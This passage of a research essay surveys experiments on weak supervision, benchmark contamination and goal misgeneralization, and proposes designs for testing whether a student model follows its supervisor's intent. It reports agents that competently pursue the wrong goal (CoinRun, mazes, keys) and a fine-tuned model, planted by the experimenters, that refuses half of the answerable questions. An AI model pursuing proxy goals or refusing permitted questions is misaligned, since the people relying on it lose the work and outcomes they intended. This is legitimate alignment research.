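Although the language was unfamiliar, the problems were ones the models could already solve in Python, such as sorting numbers, and the models found a way to translate. A designer who gives a student an unfamiliar notation should expect it to do the same kind of translation, especially if it has tools. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports that an agent learned to program in Cangjie, an unfamiliar language, by consulting the documentation and trying things out, and that it outperformed models fine-tuned on the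 language. The test covered only one language, but it is another reason not to assume that a rule will stay unfamiliar throughout an experiment.

### Random rules and students trained from scratch

A designer can keep the rule itself out of the student's prior knowledge by drawing it at random after the student's training data cutoff. With 20 possible operations and ten invented words, there are about 670 billion ways to give each word a different operation, and the training data contain no information about which one the designer drew. Researchers have applied the same idea to whole invented languages and sets of fictional facts. The designer can publish the generator but has to keep the draw private, and has to make a new one for later models because their training data may include the old one.

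The words should be random too. Psychologists have used "wug" as a nonsense word since the 1950s, so a language model will already have associations with it. Even with random words, the operations remain familiar, so a student that can already reverse a list only has to learn which word refers to that operation.

Random rules also leave the model familiar with the kind of behaviour being tested. Chat models have had a lot of practice at following instructions, and in ordinary language a third word usually matters as much as the first two, so a student may obey all three words of "wug dax lof" out of habit. Christiano had the same problem with honest answers about French, so he suggested a model that had learned StarCraft only by playing it.

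A designer who can't remove the habit can measure it by running the experiment twice with the same training examples, all one or two words long. In the first run, the designer tells the student in an English sentence that every word applies. In the second, the designer tells it that only the first two words apply. If the student obeys every word in both runs, it is following its own default, and its success in the first run is not evidence that it learned what the supervisor meant.

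Training a student from scratch on generated data removes all four kinds of latent knowledge, as in the shortest-path experiment. But such a student can't use an English explanation of the rule, and it may have no abilities for weak labels to elicit. A compromise is to train a small language model on ordinary text the designer chooses. Jiang, Liu and colleagues did this in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), using versions of GPT-2, mostly the smallest, and a corpus of 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This gives the designer control over the training data but limits the experiment to weak models. Ordinary text also brings back general skills and habits of behaviour, even if the designer filters out every mention of the rule.

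### Checking for latent answers

The simplest check is an *untrained baseline*, the student's score on the test before any training on the task. A high score means the student already has the answers or can work them out. A low score is less informative, because it doesn't show how easily the student could learn the task. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, report that the released version of GPT-2 scored 0% on both knights-and-knaves and Sudoku. After fine-tuning on each task, it scored 92.7% on knights-and-knaves and 0.8% on Sudoku.

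GPT-5.4's scores in Whitespace are a stronger warning, since they rose from 0% to 100% without any further training. A baseline should therefore give the student the same tools, examples and number of attempts as in the experiment. If the rules are random and private and the student has no evidence of them yet, even a very capable model should score no better than chance. A higher score would mean information about the rules is leaking, perhaps through the choice of words.

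A designer with access to the pretraining data can also search it for the test problems. The usual method is to look for shared strings of words. Google's report on its PaLM model, for example, counted a test item as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a search can miss paraphrases and flag unrelated texts that share common phrases.

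They also planted test items in the training data to see how much they helped. On a reading-comprehension test scored by how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, the score rose from 9.1 to 9.8 when the data contained only the test passages, and to 11.5 when it also contained the questions and answers. As more copies were added, scores on three of the four datasets rose at first but started to fall at around ten copies, and with 20 copies some were lower than with none. So even a designer who finds every copy can't work out from that how much to subtract from the score.

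Companies rarely publish their pretraining data, so outsiders rely on substitutes such as the GitHub counts that Sharma and Chopra used. These can show that a language is rare, but not that a particular model has never seen it. A word search also won't find a familiar rule described in different terms. Perturbed twins don't require access to the training data, so they are often the most practical check for memorized problems. They can't detect a memorized rule, because a student that knows the rule will solve both twins.

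### How quickly novelty wears off

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark designed to be new to the models that take it. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both AI scores use the measure that ARC Prize treats as comparable between models.

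*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how each new version of the ARC benchmark addressed weaknesses that progress on the previous one had exposed. But a rise in scores doesn't show that the answers leaked, because models may have become better at learning new games, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Some of the evidence favours this explanation. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track them. A model that remembered the solutions would have had little need to do this. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation also credited Astra with learning new environments more efficiently, though his comment appeared in OpenAI's launch announcement. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but this is weaker evidence, since a model that remembered the solutions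 would also need few actions.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Leaked answers can't explain the difference, because both scores came from the same model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, used a different harness for each model.

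A subtler kind of leakage is still possible. Developers have known the format since a preview in July 2025 and could have trained their models on similar games. That would teach a model what such games usually require without revealing any particular solution. Researchers could test how much this matters by changing the rules of existing games and comparing the scores, or by building games of a very different kind.

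An intent test can still use a domain in which models have become skilled, because the test can't show whether a student would obey instructions it is unable to carry out. The designer only has to keep the student from knowing in advance which rule the supervisor means. She can do this by drawing a new rule for each experiment, but she has to repeat the baseline for each new model and harness, since earlier results may not hold for them.

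## If nothing is latent, what can weak supervision draw out?

A student trained from scratch has no prior knowledge of the answers, but it may also have no latent abilities for weak supervision to elicit. In that case the labels have to teach the task itself, which is hard for the parts of the task that the supervisor gets wrong.

Suppose an untrained transformer learns the word-list domain only from the supervisor who stops after two words, so none of its labels shows three operations in a row. If the student then fails on "wug dax lof", it may have learned to stop where she stops, or it may never have learned to carry out three operations. A ceiling model that scores 95% shows only that a copy of the student could learn the skill from correct labels. The failure would therefore be weak evidence about intent. A student with ordinary pretraining would have the skill, but it would also have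 the habits and latent answers that the designer wanted to remove.

Several recent theoretical papers relevant to this dilemma show what a student may need to have in advance, and how it can outperform its supervisor for reasons unrelated to what she meant. They study models far simpler than a transformer, so their results can't be used to predict what a real student will do with lists of digits.

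### A warm start

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reduce the student's task to finding one direction in a space of d dimensions. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is

y = f(v* · x)

Here v* is the direction to be found, v* · x measures how far the input lies along it, and f is a fixed curve. The supervisor uses the same formula with a somewhat wrong direction. The student starts with its own direction and adjusts it slightly after each label.

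Without pretraining, the starting direction is random, and in a space with many dimensions it is almost at right angles to the correct one. With 10,000 dimensions, the correlation between them is typically about 0.01. The curves in this model are also hard to learn because they have no overall linear or quadratic trend that would reveal the direction. The paper shows that if the number of labels grows only in proportion to d, a student with a random start makes essentially no progress, even when every label is correct. This builds on an impossibility result by Jones-McCormick and colleagues.

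This kind of failure can make the PGR meaningless. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% on a two-choice test and the ceiling model scores 50%, which is chance. A student that also scores 50% then has a PGR of (50 − 60)/(50 − 60) = 1, which is a perfect result, even though the student has learned nothing. Experimenters should therefore check that the ceiling model scores higher than the supervisor before calculating the PGR, especially when the student is trained from scratch.

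The impossibility result also depends on the number of labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) cites an earlier result that the usual training method needs roughly d^(p−1) labels to find such a direction from a random start. Here d is the number of dimensions, and p is a whole number that is larger when the curve makes the direction harder to find. For 1,000 dimensions and p = 3, that is about a million labels instead of a few thousand. A student with no prior knowledge can therefore still learn, but may need far more labels than an elicitation experiment would supply.

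In the model, pretraining means finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this is close enough to v*, the student starts in a region where the pull towards the correct direction is strong enough to limit the damage from the supervisor's errors. Yao and colleagues prove that, apart from a term that vanishes as d grows,

average error after T steps ≤ a × (error at the region's edge) + (1 − a) × (floor)

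The error is the squared distance from v*, and a is a fraction that shrinks during training. The floor depends on the training step size and the supervisor's bias, so the guaranteed bound on the error doesn't shrink to zero with more training. The proof guarantees a region reaching only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, depending on the curve, although simulations suggest the region can extend to about 50 degrees.

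This guarantee keeps the student inside the region, where it is closer to the truth than any supervisor outside. But if the supervisor is inside too, the paper's inequalities imply that the floor is at least twice the supervisor's error, so the bound doesn't show that the student does better. In the simulations, students with a good start overtook the supervisor, but with prolonged training they slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level.

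Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint on labels from a supervisor model with about a billion parameters, in two reward-modelling tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did poorly. Performance rose in later checkpoints and overtook the supervisor's, then levelled off.

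This is good evidence that weak supervision works better when the student already knows something useful. But a copy of a language model from early in training has barely learned English, so it could have failed simply because it lacked ability. The paper also reports a close relationship (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness) between the student's final score and how easily a linear classifier could read the relevant concepts from the model's internal activity. The setup partly explains this relationship, because the student was also a linear classifier on top of a frozen model.

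### Choosing among known abilities

In Awano and Suzuki's setting, the correct direction again lies in a space of d dimensions, but the student's pretraining has narrowed it down to a subspace of s dimensions. Pretraining doesn't determine which direction in the subspace is correct, but the supervisor has an approximation of it. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the subspace, the supervisor scores them, and the student learns from a transformed version of the scores.

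They prove that the student can find the direction with about s^1.5 scores, however large d is. Their simulation used d = 1,024 and s = 128, which gives about 1,450 scores, ignoring constants. After 10,000 training steps, the parts of the network that had started with enough of a lead reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the correct direction. A student that learned from correct labels by standard fine-tuning had not finished after 20 million steps, and it had partly overwritten a related skill. But this second student drew its inputs from the whole space, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weak labels.

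This is close to what elicitation would mean in the word-list domain. If a student can already rotate, reverse and shorten lists, it can learn what "wug" means from a single example, because only rotation turns 3 1 4 2 into 1 4 2 3. About 40 yes-or-no answers could pick out one of the 670 billion possible assignments of 20 known operations to ten words. A student that knew no operations would also have to learn from the same labels what reversing a list is.

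But the accuracy this theorem guarantees is limited by the supervisor's own error on the task, so it doesn't show a student correcting its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki count the student as the stronger model because it also keeps other abilities that the specialised supervisor never had. In the word-list domain, their result would correspond to a student learning what "wug" means from an imperfect teacher, but it wouldn't explain why the student would obey a third word that the teacher ignores.

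*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a student that does beat its supervisor on the task itself. The correct answer has an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the supervisor and keeps the hard part from its pretraining. In the word-list domain, such a student would learn "wug" from the supervisor but obey a third word because of its pretraining.

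*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applies a similar idea to real language models. It examines complementary knowledge as a possible explanation for how a student that scores 60% can learn from a supervisor that scores 70% and end up at 75%. Two models have complementary knowledge when each gets some things right that the other gets wrong. A student with no prior knowledge has nothing to add, so the designer of a stripped domain should not expect this kind of gain.

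### Gains without any prior knowledge

A student can nevertheless beat its supervisor with no prior knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student with the same linear model and training rule. The teacher learns p coefficients from fewer than p noisy examples, and the student learns only from m fresh inputs that the teacher labels. When several sets of coefficients fit the examples perfectly, both choose the set with the smallest norm.

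If m is at least p, the labels determine every coefficient and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer labels, the student keeps only part of what the teacher learned, and it tends to keep more in the directions where the inputs vary most. Depending on how the variation is spread across directions, this partial copying can remove more of the teacher's noise than of its useful signal.

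In one simulation with 400 coefficients, the student did worse than the teacher when there were fewer than about 17 labels and better when there were more, though its advantage faded as the number of labels approached 400. In another, with noisier data, the student did better with one or two labels, worse with about 3 to 29, and better again above that. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student can't outperform the teacher this way, because it loses signal and noise in the same proportion.

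The paper also considers models that represent the inputs with different sets of random features. In this setting, the student can outperform the teacher only if it has more features, but having more is not enough. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge and colleagues found a comparable upper limit in experiments with language models, where too many labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage.

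Moniri and Hassani found a similar effect in models trained with a penalty on large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the noise in its data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the teacher's penalty is already at or above the best value, a student trained with the same kind of penalty never does better than the teacher. But a student with a kind of penalty better suited to the task can outperform even a teacher whose penalty is set to its best value.

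Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a student neural network that starts from random values and learns from a simpler, linear supervisor. Their data contain easy and hard signals, as a picture of a dog might have a face that is easy to recognize and a tail that is hard. The supervisor can recognize faces, but it does no better than chance on pictures that show only a tail. When a picture shows both, the supervisor usually gives the right label because of the face, and the student can learn from that label that tails also indicate dogs. With enough such pictures, the student can reach almost zero error, even on the pictures where the supervisor did no better than chance. When data were abundant, training the student until it fitted every label removed the benefit.

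These results don't contradict the ones about warm starts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge several proofs that weak-to-strong gains can occur without pretraining, and limit their claim of necessity to language models. The tasks also differ in difficulty. The dog example works because the supervisor's correct labels reveal the hard signal, while a curve with no simple trend gives a random student almost nothing to start from. The word-list domain could be closer to either case, depending on the operations, the network and the number of labels, and a designer would have to train a ceiling model to find out.

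### Outscoring the supervisor without following her intent

These gains make success hard to interpret. Suppose the word-list supervisor understands every instruction but is careless, giving the right list 70% of the time and a random list otherwise. Among 100 labelled examples of "wug", about 70 fit "move the first item to the end", and hardly any of the rest share another operation. A student that adopts the most common pattern will score nearly 100%, even though its supervisor scores 70%.

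This student needed only to average out her errors, though one could reasonably say that it has worked out what she meant. When the errors have a pattern, averaging reinforces them instead. If she always stops after two words, all her labels for three-word instructions fit the wrong rule, and a thousand more would only strengthen the evidence for it. Burns and colleagues compared these kinds of error in a simple linear model. In one condition, the supervisor's errors came from using only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce them exactly. In another, the errors were random noise, and a third mixed the two. They concluded that the structure of the errors matters greatly, as well as their number. Averaging may also explain some gains in chess models, which a later section discusses.

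The other rival explanation is a bias towards simple rules. The linear models' preference for small coefficients is a mathematical version of this bias. In the word-list domain, "obey every word" may be simpler for a network than "obey the first two words and ignore the rest", because the second rule requires it to keep count. A student trained only on one- and two-word examples might then obey a third word merely because the first rule was easier to learn.

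### Teaching the operations before the words

A designer could get around the dilemma by training the student in two stages. The designer first teaches it the abilities it needs, in a notation unrelated to the test, and the weak supervisor then shows it how to use them. No published experiment appears to have carried out this full procedure, so the details here are design reasoning.

In the first stage, a program writes many traces that use codes instead of invented words. If K7 moves the first item to the end, K2 reverses the list and K5 drops the last item, one trace might be "A, 3 1 4 2, K7 K2 K5, 3 2 4". Nobody labels the traces as right or wrong. The student learns to predict the next symbol, as a language model does with text.

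The letter A at the beginning means every code applies. If all traces followed that rule, the student would learn to obey every symbol, which is the problem the designer was trying to avoid. Half of the traces should therefore begin with B, which means only the first two codes apply. The same example would then be "B, 3 1 4 2, K7 K2 K5, 3 2 4 1". This gives the student equal practice with both rules, and the letters let the designer state an intention to a student that can't read English.

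In the second stage, the weak supervisor teaches the invented words. She begins every example with A but still stops after two words, so her labels are correct for short instructions and usually contradict the letter A on longer ones. Finally, the designer gives the student new three-word instructions beginning with A and counts the intended answers, the supervisor's answers and all others.

She also tests the student on the codes again. If it still gives 3 2 4 for "K7 K2 K5" but gives 3 2 4 1 for "wug dax lof", and it knows each word separately, a lack of skill at three operations probably doesn't explain the error. If it now fails on the codes too, the second stage may have damaged the skill. A second copy of the student should skip the first stage, to show how much of the result depends on the abilities learned there. A third should receive correct labels in the second stage to provide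 the strong ceiling.

The designer could also save copies of the student throughout the first stage and run the second stage from each one. This would repeat the earlier Pythia and OLMo test in a domain where she can measure exactly which operations each copy has learned. If weak supervision began to work only after the student could carry out three codes in a row, that would be much clearer evidence for elicitation.

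Some experiments suggest that abilities can carry over in this way. The shortest-path experiment also had two stages, although all the labels in its second stage were correct. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that training a model on long inputs in one synthetic task helped it handle longer inputs in another, but only when the tasks were related. The traces in the first stage should therefore resemble the later task in everything except the notation. The paper also found that pretraining on ordinary text helped. The experimenters fine-tuned copies of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, saved at different points in pretraining, and the later copies did better on longer arithmetic and maze problems.

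*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It examined transformers that had learned to combine two facts, such as a person's country of birth and that country's capital. When the first fact was new, such as a new person's country of birth, the models could often combine it immediately with a capital they already knew. When the second fact was new, such as a new country's capital, they found the right country but could not retrieve its capital without much more training.

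The two-stage recipe puts the new knowledge in the first step, which is the more favourable place. The student has to connect "wug" with an operation and then apply that operation to a list, which it has practised. But a three-word instruction requires both steps three times, and a student that can combine two facts may still fail on a longer chain. The ceiling model would show whether the chain is too long for this student to learn.

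### When the intended rule is the harder one

The recipe alone doesn't rule out a preference for simple rules. To test for that, the designer needs an intended rule more complex than its rival. This control is also design reasoning. The intended rule could be that every third word applies twice. It gives the same results as "every word applies once" on instructions of one or two words, and often different results on longer ones. For "wug dax lof" and the list 3 1 4 2, applying "lof" once gives 3 2 4, while applying it twice gives 3 2.

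The designer can run the experiment in both directions. In the first version, she intends every word to apply once, but the supervisor's labels for long instructions apply every third word twice. In the second version, the two rules change places. As before, the student practises both rules equally in the first stage, and a letter at the beginning of each example states which one the designer intends. Three kinds of student would then give different pairs of answers:

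| | "Once" intended, supervisor applies "twice" | "Twice" intended, supervisor applies "once" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated intention | 3 2 4 | 3 2 |
| Copies the supervisor | 3 2 | 3 2 4 |
| Prefers the simpler rule | 3 2 4 | 3 2 4 |

With only the first version of the experiment, we couldn't distinguish a student that follows the stated intention from one that prefers simple rules. Averaging out errors can't explain a good result in either version, because the supervisor makes the same mistake every time.

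A rule that is short in English isn't necessarily simple for a neural network, so the designer has to measure complexity. She could train fresh copies of the student on correct labels for each rule and count how many examples they need to learn it. The more complex rule may also be harder to carry out because it involves an extra operation, so she should compare the weakly supervised student's performance on each rule with that of a copy trained on correct labels for the same rule.

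A student could still follow the letter in both versions just because it had far more practice with the letters than with the supervisor's labels. The designer can test this by varying the amount of practice in the first stage. If slightly less practice makes the student switch to the supervisor's answers, its success depended on the balance between letter practice and supervisor labels, and doesn't reliably predict what it would do under heavier supervision.

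## What have procedurally generated environments shown?

The two-stage recipe is untried, but researchers have often trained an agent in environments where two goals earn the same reward and then tested it where the goals require different behavior. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning in simple video games, where the reward comes from the game instead of human raters. The designer can set the level generator to keep one feature, such as the position of the goal, the same in every training level and then vary it in the test levels.

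*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that gets stuck or runs into an enemy fails differently, because it lacks the ability to play the new levels.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. The agent then played new levels with the coin in a random place. It still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

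An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, which complicates scoring this test. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the coin invisible to check whether its agent was ignoring it, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

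"Go to the end" is also only a guess at what the agent learned, since it could have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. So different parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

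"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports similar failures in mazes. A mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was somewhere else. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer intended.

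In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Here the rival goal, collecting keys, was a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. The agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

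Langosco and colleagues make "competent pursuit" of a goal precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some goal, or it was a "device" that reacts only to the kind of square in front of it. They count a path as goal misgeneralization when its reward is low but the first explanation makes it more probable. They tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, some leading to the wrong place and others wandering mostly at random. The method gave the misdirected paths a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, and the wandering ones about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

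Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do so. This requirement distinguishes student A, which copied its supervisor, from student B, which got three-word instructions wrong in other ways.

### How much variety is enough?

The CoinRun agent's training levels varied a great deal, but the position of the coin did not. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000), the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Randomizing the coin's position in a larger share of levels increased this further.

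More levels of the same kind don't have this effect. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many. Their agent still ran to the end of the level if the coin had always been there during training. But when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere.

The mouse in the maze task needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

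Training on short games can also hide the difference between two goals. In a gridworld (a game played on a grid of squares) that Shah and colleagues built, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn no points. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so shields are worth collecting. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in 200-step games after the monsters had gone, and so got fewer apples. Training on 100-step games fixed the problem.

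The short games contained evidence of the intended goal, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that overvalued shields still scored well enough that training didn't correct it. Two goals can therefore be practically indistinguishable in training even when their rewards differ slightly.

### Choosing levels by regret

If the informative levels are rare, a training program could look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with a quantity called regret:

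regret = best possible score in a level − the agent's score in that level

They also define which levels are informative. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every optimal strategy for the rival goal is also optimal for the intended one. For example, if the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner gets the cheese anyway. A level is *distinguishing* if at least one optimal strategy for the rival goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C. Distinguishing levels are the game equivalent of distinguishing inputs, except that they compare whole strategies instead of single answers.

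Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and one maze in a hundred is distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. Training rarely finds a perfect strategy, and if it can stop at any strategy within 0.01 of the best average, it can end with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance of the training, a strategy that perfectly pursues the rival goal can count as nearly optimal. They claim only that training could find such a strategy.

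Minimax regret training uses a second program, the adversary, to choose the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent to do well on them. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret in ordinary mazes and a regret of up to 1 in distinguishing mazes, so the adversary gives it only distinguishing mazes. The paper proves that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some tolerance of the minimum, its average score on any mixture of the available levels is within that tolerance of the best possible.

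Real adversaries are less thorough. The paper tested two, both of which store high-regret levels for the agent to practise on. One only replays levels the generator has already produced, while the other also makes small edits to them. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the intended behaviour, but training with either adversary worked at 1%. Ordinary training also needed about 10% in a keys-and-chests game, but it worked at 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish and the rival goal is to reach the dish.

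The editing adversary was most effective when it had the best possible score for each level. With these scores, it mostly prevented the failure in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The scores came from a graph algorithm, which can compute them in a small gridworld but not in most real tasks.

Without that algorithm, the adversary estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved in the level. This worked badly in keys and chests, where the agent rarely scored well in distinguishing levels because they had few chests. The adversary underestimated the best possible score in those levels, and therefore the regret, so the editing version did worse than ordinary training. An adversary also can't replay distinguishing levels that the generator never produced. When the generator produced none, the editing version succeeded only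 if its edits could create them.

### Showing the agent the new levels

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity in CoinRun without any rewards from levels with a moved coin. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works in stages:

1. The agent trains on the usual levels, with the coin at the end, and records which situations earn a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places and saves images from the first 50 steps, without receiving any reward.
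3. The algorithm compares the two sets of images and produces two possible reward functions, which turned out to correspond to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.
4. A person looks at a typical image for each one and picks the coin.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

This agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for the program that only moved right. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, without the person's choice, reached 65.4%. The full ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. However, the ACE agent had practised in levels with moved coins and the standard agent had not, so part of the gain could have come from familiarity. The algorithm is also proprietary, so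 it is hard for outsiders to check how it arrived at the two functions.

The person's choice matters most for intent generalization. A single answer was enough because anyone can tell a coin from a wall. But a supervisor choosing between 3 2 4 and 3 2 4 1 as the result of "wug dax lof" would confidently pick the wrong one if they stopped after two words.

Two other proposals rely on a judge. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues (2024) explore letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) have a language model identify situations where the agent might fail, and they train a reward model on the language model's preferences. The language model can be wrong about these situations, so this method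 is closer to weak supervision than the CoinRun experiments are. It would become an intent test if the experimenter also controlled where the judge made mistakes.

### Goals left over from earlier training

The agents described so far each learned one task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in generated mazes to reach an object such as a red cross, then retrained most of them to reach a different one. They tested 108 of these agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 games per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

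The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored every object based on some of the pairs and could then predict the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. If both goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, while the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise.

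A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises the goal's value to 2, dividing any increase equally between the two features:

| | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
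| After retraining on black crosses | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The black cross starts the second stage with a value of 1 because of its shape, so it needs only one more point. Nothing in that stage lowers the value of red, and the agent ends up preferring red crosses to the black ones it was just trained to find. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

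Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The studies used different objects and networks, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so it isn't clear what explains the difference. A designer would need to measure such preferences for each student and domain. The first stage of a two-stage recipe is likely to give the student preferences as well as abilities.

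### Worlds with instructions

In CoinRun, nobody tells the agent to get the coin, but other generated worlds include instructions, which give the agent some evidence of what the designer wants. BabyAI, for example, generates rooms of coloured objects and simple commands such as "go to the red ball", and a program checks whether the agent has obeyed. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2023) extended BabyAI to generate feedback in words as well. Agents trained with this feedback performed better in new situations, even when tested without it. But the program based the feedback on what had actually happened in the game, so the agents were learning from a reliable supervisor.

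How an agent uses an instruction also affects how well it generalizes. *From Language to Goals* (2019) compared an agent that learned to turn commands directly into actions with a system that first turned each command into a reward function and then worked out how to earn the reward. The system that used reward functions coped with new tasks and scenes, while the direct agent generalized poorly. This suggests that a student could fail an intent test because of how it connects words to actions, even if its supervisor's labels were fine.

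Language models can misgeneralize despite an explicit instruction. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, a prompt describing a computer that asks for the values of any unknown variables in an expression and then gives the answer. The prompt was followed by ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first output the question "What's 6?" The examples also fit the rule "ask at least one question before answering", which the model tended to follow even though the prompt contradicted it.

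In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme failure. They fine-tuned a small language model to respond to multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and "Bob" the rest. Alice answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B. Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model took on the Alice persona almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were the same.

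The reward was correct throughout, and the model had been able to answer both sets of questions. Training selected a behaviour the model already had, as weak labels are supposed to do in elicitation, but this behaviour included refusing half the questions. The experimenters had planted the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often such failures arise on their own.

Language-model agents that carry out longer tasks also fail in more varied ways than game-playing agents do. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) sorts their errors into eight types, including misreading the instruction, guessing instead of looking something up, and breaking a core constraint to satisfy a secondary one. In an intent test with such agents, researchers would need to separate these errors before interpreting the "any other answer" column.

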